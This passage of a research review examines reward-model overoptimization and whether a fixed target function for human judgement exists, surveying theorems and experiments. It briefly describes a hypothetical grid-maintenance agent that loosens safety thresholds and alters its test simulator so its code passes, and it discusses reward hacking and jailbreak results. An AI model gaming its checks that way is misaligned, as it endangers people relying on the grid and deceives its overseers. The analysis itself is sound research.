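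Hindsight can distort any such argument. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that unless people fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome, they can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. Developers could guard against this by recording their verdicts on hypothetical cases before optimizing. If the system then violated a firm verdict, the specification was wrong. If the developers had left the case blank because they couldn't agree, that would be some evidence that the concept was open there.

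Großmann also describes how a system might change the values by which people later judge it, a possibility that no list of verdicts would cover. For example, widespread use of AI might make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. A function that was right when developers fitted it to people's verdicts would then be wrong a year later. Dating each verdict would record the shift but wouldn't predict the next one. He accepts that it is more plausible to align a system with principles from a fair process than with one fixed set of values, but thinks the difficulty then becomes defining "fair". Spizzirri makes a similar objection to encoding a procedure for constructing values.

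Spizzirri's position would be weaker if better-sourced data kept raising the breaking point of a fixed score, or if people who judged the same outputs again years later, after living with the system, kept their considered verdicts. Spizzirri also sets a stricter test, under which the theory would be refuted by a closed system that stays aligned as it becomes more capable, meets new conditions and acts more independently. A summarizer can't provide that test. Spizzirri allows that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision, so neither its success under light optimization nor its failure under heavy optimization is much evidence about the trap.

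## Mathematical results on proxies for a target that exists

Researchers who study overoptimization mathematically usually assume that something like an exact form of "a good summary" exists, though philosophers disagree about whether it does. They write down a true utility function, have an optimizer maximize a different function, and work out what happens to the true utility. In many of these models the true utility eventually falls, so a breakdown can't by itself show that no true function exists. The models also bear on the worked example's assumption that a breakdown has a 0.95 chance of occurring if a true function exists, because some kinds of error in a score cause a downturn and others don't.

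### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The true utility U strictly increases in every attribute. Increasing any attribute uses up resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also strictly increases in every attribute. Both functions are continuous, and each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases in some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot changes the state until the proxy reaches its maximum.

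They prove that if this process settles on a state, every ignored attribute is at its lower bound there. If an ignored attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score. In a 48-token summary, for example, phrases like "she suspects" take up space. If a score rewards the number of topics covered and ignores how certain the poster was, a strong enough optimizer will delete every such phrase to fit in another topic.

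Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, none of which can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. So a true utility function that is a simple sum can produce the usual overoptimization curve.

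Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Going far enough in any direction then either violates the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or brings true utility below u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any such proxy and any u, optimization pushes true utility to u or below as long as the lower bound of an ignored attribute is low enough.

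The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is highest at x = y = log₂ 10, about 3.32 each, where it is about 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes x alone ends where y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. True utility therefore falls if the optimizer starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but rises if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

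Compactness holds in both cases, so it is not enough to tell a harmful proxy from a mildly useful one. The outcome depends on the lower bound on beauty. If beauty could fall to −2, the optimizer would end at about (4.30, −2), with a true utility of 2.30, and people would be worse off from either starting point.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Let true utility be σ(x + y), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1. Then every state has utility above 0, however low its x, so the set for u = 0 is unbounded. But σ doesn't change the ranking of states. The optimizer goes to the same corner as before, and true utility still falls, from 0.998 at the starting point (3, 3) to 0.986.

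Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some ignored feature is above its lower bound. The optimizer drives all the ignored features to their lower bounds, so it can't end at such a state. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state where that feature is at its lower bound is worse than the start. The optimizer then eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Minimal Balance holds for both starts in the example, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3), since the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25.

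Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, and the main difficulty is deciding whether it is true of a real case. It is plausible for a summarizer, since no amount of coverage would make up for losing all accuracy. It also requires very little of the true utility function, because it depends only on which states are better than others, and Neth notes that this ordering need not be complete. Someone who can't rank the two summaries of the wedding post could still rank both above a summary with no accuracy. The same breakdown would then follow whether or not an exact score exists.

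Neither condition determines whether the optimizer passes a breaking point. Starting from (2, 2), it might first raise x to 4 without changing y, bringing true utility to 6, and then give up beauty until true utility falls to 4.25. If it instead moved in a straight line to the same final state, true utility would rise slowly throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who replaces the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy covers only the attributes that are currently worth the most and the least relative to their cost, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. If the compactness condition holds, U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth, this process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that people would need to be able to measure every attribute, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. Still, the result is relevant to Spizzirri's case for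 specifications that stay open to revision, because revising the proxy works here where a fixed proxy fails, although the true utility function never changes. So finding that regular revision prevents breakdowns does not show that the intended concept lacks a fixed function.

### Random errors

A reward model reads the whole text, so it may not ignore any feature completely. Its mistakes could instead resemble noise. Let X be the true score of an output and Z an error that averages zero, so that the proxy score is S = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then

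E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

A gain in proxy score is thus split between true quality and error in proportion to their variances. If X has a standard deviation of 1 and Z of 0.5, true quality's share is 0.8, so an output that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better. If Z has a standard deviation of 2, the share is 0.2 and the same output is on average 1 point better. The average true gain is always smaller than the proxy gain, but it stays positive however strong the optimization.

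So the simplest version of the missing-data explanation, in which sparse data add random errors to the scores, doesn't predict overoptimization. A downturn is evidence that the errors are of some other kind, but it doesn't settle whether X exists.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the result beyond normal distributions. Suppose we keep only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. If X has a finite mean and no upper limit, Z is independent of X, and Z has a tail thin enough that P(Z > t + 1) / P(Z > t) goes to zero as t rises, then the average true score of the selected outputs grows without limit. The paper has a similar theorem for a model that maximizes the proxy score minus a KL penalty. If X and Z are independent and both *light-tailed*, which means that very large values are at least exponentially rare, the true score grows without limit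 as the penalty shrinks to zero.

These theorems describe the limit, but true scores can fall temporarily along the way. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one output in a hundred, regardless of quality, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its proxy score. A sample of 20 usually has no output with the phrase, and best-of-20 returns an output about 1.5 points above the mean on average. A sample of 200 usually has two or three, so best-of-200 typically selects from only those and averages about 0.8. A sample of 10,000 has about a hundred, and the best of them averages 2.5. An experimenter who stopped at 200 would report overoptimization, although the proxy's error is independent of quality and never exceeds 10 points.

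### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, strong optimization can lose everything that mild optimization gained. Kwa and colleagues again assume that X and Z are independent and that X has a finite mean. They also assume that Z is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, and that the tail of X is thinner than that of Z by more than a factor of t. The average true score of the selected outputs then returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly all the very high proxy scores come from very large errors, which are about as likely on a bad output as on a good one.

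A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. Suppose the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, so a score above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A model that raises this to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points on average. Its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, a tenth of the formula's value for best-of-two. If true scores are light-tailed, their average can't move far at such a low KL.

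This proves that such models exist, but training may never find them. The researchers think the proxy score and the KL would more likely both keep growing. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for token sequences with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The best sequence from the search scored only about 1.9 points above average, and a model that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist.

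### Errors that depend on quality

If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true score. In their example, the true score X is standard normal. The error is zero for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it is normal with a variance of 4. The proxy is right on average at every true score, but a very high proxy score nearly always belongs to a middling output with a large positive error. Among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, the average true score is about 0.7 for a threshold of 1 and about 0.3 for a threshold of 4. This average doesn't grow without limit as the threshold rises. It eventually approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because middling outputs near X = 1 need the smallest errors to pass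 the threshold.

Developers could check whether a reward model's errors are independent of quality. If they are, a better output is at least as likely to pass the selection threshold as a worse one, whatever the distribution of errors, so the selected outputs can't be worse on average than random outputs from the starting model. If heavy selection does make outputs worse on average, the errors must tend to favour bad outputs. This could happen because the reward model saw too few such outputs in training, or because labelers mistook them for good ones.

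### Low average error and unhackable proxies

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on data it has not seen. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied what a low average error guarantees in a decision process with finitely many states and actions. They measured *regret*, or how far the optimized system falls short of the best possible one on the true reward. If every combination of state and action has a positive probability in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. The error required depends on how rare the rarest combination is. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can have an average error that low and still lead to high regret.

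Suppose a post has 1,000 possible summaries, equally common in the data, with true scores from 0 to 1. A reward model scores 999 of them exactly but gives the worst one, whose true score is 0, a score of 1.01. Its average error is about 0.001, yet an optimizer picks the worst summary. To rule this out from the average error alone, that error would have to be below about 0.001. There are more than 10^225 strings of 48 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the required error would be too small for such a guarantee to be useful for a real summarizer. Wentworth's bound avoids this problem because it limits the error on every output, not just the average. The new result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that a typical reward model with a low average error leads to high regret.

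Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one available policy (way of acting) to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that when the available policies include every way of randomizing over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions rates all policies equally. When only finitely many policies are available, other unhackable proxies exist.

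The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. For example, the two readers who weight accuracy and coverage differently agree about most pairs of summaries, but trading a little coverage for the same amount of accuracy pleases one and displeases the other.

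Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, but a hackable proxy doesn't always break down. A score with independent normal errors is hackable because it ranks some worse outputs above better ones, yet selecting for it never lowers the average true score.

### How much a designer would have to communicate

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer communicates a proxy to the agent, which learns about its environment and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

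They compare the result with two baselines. An agent that acts without any information is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They count a result as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below some threshold v between these baselines. To avoid catastrophe, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

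(1/p) × d(v, w)

bits of information about the true reward. Here w is the average true reward under the arbitrary objective plus half a standard deviation, and d(v, w) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. The *attainability* p is the largest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could produce it. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of what the agent can bring about.

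The factor 1/p arises because the agent needs alternatives in case a safe outcome is unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer must identify about a million safe outcomes before one is likely to be available. With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy would need about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs.

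Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes of information. They reason that one outcome, a full record of everything the agent will observe, could take terabytes to specify. But identifying some safe outcome takes far less information than specifying a particular one, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. By their formula, it takes about seven bits if one outcome in a hundred is safe. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are, so the theorem is weak support for calling the requirement "prohibitive".

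They acknowledge that the independence assumption is also unrealistic, because under it, learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. They extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with independent rewards across groups. They then argue that 1/p stays just as large if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If at least one member of each group were usually attainable, 1/p would be close to 1. A summarizer can output any text, so if the outcome is just the text, p is 1 anyway and the bound falls to a few bits.

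The result is more relevant to agents that act in the world. The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer can forbid each trick once someone notices it, but there are too many to list in advance.

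Another of their theorems, on weak optimization, assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes and that the policies that look best in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. Under these assumptions, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that contains at most that much information and still does better than acting without information, provided that the optimization pressure is low enough. So even when a true reward function exists, slight pressure can help and extreme pressure can be disastrous.

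### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Developers could avoid overoptimization by stopping just before the breaking point, if they knew where it was. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) claims that nobody can locate it in advance. It cites work by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, who proved for particular families of distributions that the effect of strong optimization depends on how heavy the tails of the true goal and the proxy's error are. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimization remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't tell which case they are in, because they can't express the goal mathematically and so can't know how the errors are distributed.

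That last step is not fully justified. Nobody had a formula for a good summary, but labelers could still compare summaries at each level of optimization, and their judgements give some information about the errors. The main difficulty is that a sample contains few extreme errors. In the example of the phrase worth 10 points, a developer who inspects 50 ordinary outputs has a 60% chance of never seeing the phrase, even though it largely determines which output best-of-200 selects. The claim is therefore convincing if it means that nobody can guarantee where the breaking point lies. Rough forecasts may still be possible, since experiments with a known target have produced fairly regular curves.

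Maier and colleagues also doubt that even an individual has a coherent utility function. If they are right, the error is undefined for some outputs, and the theorems about its tail don't apply to those outputs.

If developers can't know the breaking point in advance, survival is much weaker evidence. In the worked example, survival under strong optimization lowered the probability that no function exists from 0.30 to 0.08. But developers observe survival only up to the pressure they have tested, and the score might break under slightly more. Suppose a specification survives the tested pressure with probability 0.5 if a function exists and 0.4 if none does. Its survival then lowers the probability that no function exists only from 0.30 to about 0.26.

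Developers could still test whether more data moves the breaking point, because they only need to find that point after each run, by having people judge outputs at several levels of optimization. Neth points out that even noticing a decline can be hard, since the harm may come late or affect things nobody can measure, and true utility may also fall for unrelated reasons. These problems are fairly small for summaries, which a labeler can compare with the original post in a few minutes, but much larger for an agent that has loosened an energy grid's safety thresholds, because the damage might not appear until the next storm.

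## Mathematical results in which no single score exists

The theorems about proxies assume that a true utility function exists. Other theorems start from a pattern of judgements or a list of requirements and prove that no function of a certain kind can satisfy it. In these cases the no-fixed-function explanation is provably right, but only for functions with particular inputs and a particular form. Adding one input or dropping one requirement often makes a function possible.

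### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose a post has three good summaries, A, B and C, and its readers fall into three equal groups. The first group ranks the summaries A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the preferences of the two-thirds majorities form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*.

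A score that agreed with every majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, with equally many votes on each pair, all three summaries get the same score. To see why, let d be the score of the majority's choice in one pair minus the score of the other summary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a reader's actual choice, and its average on that pair is

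−(2/3) log σ(d) − (1/3) log σ(−d) = log(1 + e^(−d)) + d/3.

The three differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero, so the d/3 terms cancel. The remaining loss is convex, so it is smallest when the three differences are equal. Because they add up to zero, they must then all be zero, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693 per comparison. A model that assigned a probability of two thirds to each majority preference would have a loss of 0.637. Collecting more votes doesn't shrink this gap of about 0.057.

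Whichever summary the system returns, two thirds of the readers would prefer another (C to A, B to C, or A to B). If the developer records each reader's group, an exact score exists for each group. Scoring the summaries 10, 5 and 0 in that group's order of preference brings the loss below 0.01. This solves the problem for a system that can write differently for different readers, but not for a newspaper that has to print one summary for everybody.

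*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score can give the majority's choice the higher number in every comparison between two outputs if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The proof assumes that each person can rank all the outputs and that no vote is tied. The result covers every possible score because it depends only on which output gets the higher number.

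They also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. For a fixed number of labelers, at least three, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They conclude that systems trained on a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively, which seems too strong. In the more general of their two models, each labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining outputs, with probability proportional to its weight λ. A labeler therefore ranks output i above output j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log λ. So the population as a whole has an exact score, and the cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of the population. For a given set of outputs with different weights, asking enough people would remove the cycles, as expected under the missing-data explanation.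 *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as being about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem is about a growing number of outputs.

A cycle may not matter for choosing the best output either. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses. Three form a cycle, but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them. No score fits all the majorities, yet a pooled reward model would still rank first the fourth response, which has the highest average share of the votes.

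A function that takes two summaries and returns the share of readers who prefer the first can also represent cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a theorem that splits the log-odds of such a function into a difference between two ordinary scores and a purely cyclic remainder. In the three-group example, the log-odds are log 2 for each majority. Each summary wins one comparison and loses the other by that amount, so the ordinary scores are all zero and the cyclic remainder equals the full log-odds.

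A function that compares summaries still needs a rule for choosing one. One proposal is to use a Nash equilibrium, which here is a way of choosing summaries that no other way beats more than half the time. For the three groups, this means returning each summary a third of the time. No score makes this mixture the unique best policy, because its expected score is the average of the three summaries' scores, and at least one summary must score that high on its own. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The mixture is fair to the groups, but whichever summary it returns, two thirds of the readers would prefer a different one.

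### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model converges to when there is hidden context, such as who is judging. They assume unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a model that can represent any function, and a small penalty on large scores. The model then ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an output wins against the alternatives. In the three-group example, all three Borda counts are equal.

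Pooling everyone's comparisons can produce a bad ranking even if a score that fits every majority exists. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so a pooled reward model scores red highest. But three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours, and scores of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green would agree with every majority. If nobody had compared green with anything, the model would have scored blue highest. A developer who sees most people reject the option a model scores highest therefore can't conclude that no score fits their votes.

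Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the Borda count with average utility. The two give the same ranking if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every output, as labelers' mistakes might. They can differ if some people care much more than others. Suppose that 80% of the admissions chatbot's customers lose 1 unit when it mentions the Pell Grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the votes go against it. If the 20% gain only 2 units, the average falls to −0.4, but the votes stay the same.

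That is why they can prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons always recovers the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited data. This result fits the faulty-source explanation better than the no-fixed-function explanation, because average utility is a function of the question and the answer, but the comparisons don't contain enough information to find it. Developers could instead ask people to rate how much each answer is worth to them. Fitting those ratings by least squares would recover the average, provided that people use the scale in the same way.

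### Rewards that depend only on the current step

A score can also fail because it rewards each part of an output separately. Suppose a system has to spell two words, and either "colour" and "centre" or "color" and "center" is fine, but a mixture isn't. If each spelling has its own reward and an output's score is the sum of its two rewards, the two consistent outputs have the same combined score as the two mixed ones, because each pair of outputs contains all four spellings. The consistent outputs therefore can't both score higher than both mixed ones, whatever the four rewards are.

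In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in general. A *Markov reward* depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier events. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Their environments have finitely many states and actions, and their policies are deterministic. A reward expresses a task if the resulting values fit it exactly. They proved that some tasks of each type have no suitable Markov reward. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, with any direction allowed, when the state records only the agent's position.

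Adding the previous direction to the state removes the difficulty, because the agent can then be rewarded whenever it repeats that direction. Similarly, a reward model that scores the finished text can penalize mixed spelling. Another remedy is to use several rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterizes it.

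Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, many with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Random sets of policies may not resemble tasks that anybody wants done, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. With it, a developer working in a small, fully known environment can settle whether a reward exists without optimizing anything. However, they show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

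### Four intuitions about populations

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that high-stakes AI systems should not have a utility function. He relies on theorems from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes where different numbers of people exist. The simplest of these, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible conditions together produce a cycle in the ranking of outcomes.

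The *Quality Condition* requires that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose that the first population is a million people at welfare level 100, and that levels 1 to 3 count as barely worth living. Now raise the million to 101 and add a large group of people at 1. The *Dominance Addition Condition* implies that the result is no worse, because the original people are all better off and the new lives are worth living. If the added group is large enough, the *Inequality Aversion Condition* implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2. The *Egalitarian Dominance Condition* implies that the same number of people at 3 would be better still. So this population at 3 is better than the million at 100, which contradicts the Quality Condition.

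No function that gives every population a number can satisfy all four conditions. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people's choices doesn't help, because a learned function still ranks all populations. Unlike the disagreement among the three groups of readers, this conflict can also occur within one person, so recording who is judging won't remove it.

Großmann cites this work as showing that no single objective satisfies all reasonable requirements. This is accurate, but a single objective is possible if one requirement is given up. Total welfare, for example, satisfies every condition except Quality, which some philosophers think is the right one to give up. Eckersley replies that adopting any such view would be irresponsible while people are so uncertain and divided. That is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't show that no correct ranking exists.

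Eckersley proposes two alternatives to a complete ranking. A system could leave some comparisons open, in which case it must leave at least two steps of the cycle open, because if only one were open, the others would determine it. Or it could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. In an n-step cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of the n conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With four conditions, at least one has a 25% or higher chance of being violated. He says the second approach allows for an ultimately correct ranking that nobody knows yet.

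### A proof that nobody can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that harm cannot be completely specified. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and S the specification. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O before anyone consults S. The theorem is that the mutual information I(O;S) is less than H(O) whenever O is external to S.

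The proof has two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that is absent from S. A perfect specification would determine O completely, so no specification is perfect. But by definition

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S),

where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. The theorem is therefore equivalent to H(O|S) > 0, and this is exactly what the proof takes "external" to mean. It shows only that a specification that leaves something out is incomplete.

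If "external" means only that the standard exists independently of the specification, the theorem is false. For example, a country may set its speed limit at 120 km/h, and a car's software can copy that number and classify every speed correctly. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about its territory, but a map can still correctly record which countries share a border. Young would need a separate argument that every specification misses some of what counts as harm, which is the claim in dispute.

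The conclusion also doesn't support the no-fixed-function explanation, because Young defines O as a function from situations to verdicts. If the theorem held, it would show that developers can't capture a function that exists. Young then proposes measuring H(O) by how much people disagree, which is a different quantity. If everybody agreed about 1,000 cases and judged half of them harmful, disagreement would be zero but H(O) would be one bit. Young accepts that the assumptions about external reference could be challenged.

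A better example in the paper is a medical system that must minimize harm and can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Perhaps neither choice is right, but that would follow from Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, and the entropy calculation adds nothing to it.

Exact definitions of harm exist. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Anyone applying this definition has to choose the default and a causal model, and people may dispute both. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls existing attempts to explain the nature of harm "a mess", so no definition is generally accepted.

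*Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the narrower claim that algorithms can't reason robustly about harm if their objectives depend only on what actually happens. In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment. One drug saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody. A second saves all 50 but kills 20 patients who would have lived without it. Eighty patients survive in either case, so an objective that counts survivors rates the drugs equally, though many people would say that only the second does harm. An objective that also depends on what would have happened without treatment can rate them differently. In practice, what would have happened is hard to learn, since no doctor sees the same patient both treated and untreated.

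### Larger classes of functions

In all these cases, proving that no function exists requires first restricting its inputs, its outputs, or the judgements it must respect. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to training on human feedback. The theorem shows that no procedure can handle every pattern of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over some choice of their own. This conflict does not arise for an assistant that serves one person, and a company could avoid it by dropping one of the requirements.

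But developers can't always use the larger class. A separate score for each group doesn't help the newspaper, and when a model leaves a comparison open, someone still has to choose. So the larger class can remove the mathematical impossibility without making the decision any easier.

### Traces in the data and under optimization

Developers could easily find a strong cycle by collecting repeated votes on the same outputs. In the three-group example, a correct pairwise model gains 0.057 nats over the Bradley–Terry model with each vote, so after 100 votes the data would typically be about 290 times as probable under the pairwise model. If the majorities were only 51%, the gain would be 0.0002 nats per vote, and the same evidence would take about 28,000 votes. Huang and colleagues report that adding a cyclic part improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23% with one base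 model. This small gain suggests that cycles matter little on that test, and some of it may come from using a more flexible model.

Hidden context can be detected even when the comparisons form no cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated the share of variation in scores that the text accounts for. With one version of their method, the share was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness, 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop is more informative than the value itself, because another version of the method gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone.

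They also tested the scores on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary score fitted to the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a score fitted to harmlessness alone. When they ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate from one version of their method, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

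If the cycles come from mixing groups with different orderings, splitting the data correctly should remove them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation for language models, whose pooled choices can contain cycles even if each choice comes from one of several consistent orderings. Cycles that persist in one person's considered judgements would be much stronger evidence against a fixed score. Researchers could show people the four steps of Arrhenius's argument and see whether they withdraw one of their judgements, and whether they withdraw the same one a month later.

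In a cycle, the three summaries have equal fitted scores, so small errors determine which one the optimizer picks, and the choice may change whenever the developer refits the model. Optimization therefore doesn't produce the usual rise and fall. If the developer instead keeps replacing the current summary with the one that most readers prefer to it, the system goes from A to C to B and back to A. Nothing has improved after three updates, even though readers preferred each new summary to the last by two to one.

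A cycle also does not explain why people would almost unanimously reject the optimized outputs. If every reader ranks a garbled summary D below A, B and C, the pooled model gives D the lowest score and the optimizer avoids it. In the spelling example, however, a reward that scores each word separately can lead to a mixture of spellings that everyone dislikes. That agreement indicates that a function of the whole text would work, and that the developer's reward depends on too little of the text.

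## Experiments in which the true target is known exactly

When human labelers reject an over-optimized summary, researchers can't look up its correct score to see where the reward model went wrong. They can avoid this problem by having a computer program supply the labels, which makes the true target a fixed function that the labels match. If a learned specification still breaks down, the cause can't be faulty labels or the lack of a fixed function. These experiments therefore serve as a control. If a pattern appears in them, finding the same pattern with human labelers is little evidence that the labelers' concept has no exact form.

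### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues reused a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project as their gold model. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and set aside 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

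These labels don't have the problems that make human labels hard to interpret. The same pair always gets the same label, no two labelers disagree, and the preferences can't form a cycle. The gold score still rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, so a breakdown can happen even when an exact target function exists and every label agrees with it.

The gold model's scores are correct only by stipulation, as one of the paper's examples shows. The instruction was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 with a small proxy selected "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. This is ordinary overoptimization. Best-of-30,000 then selected a long-winded answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. By the gold score, that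 answer is better than "A sponge", though most people would presumably disagree.

The gold model is also a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so the proxies may be able to imitate it more easily than a person's idea of a good response. If so, proxies fitted to human labels would break down sooner, even if those labels also come from an exact function.

### Where the curve peaks

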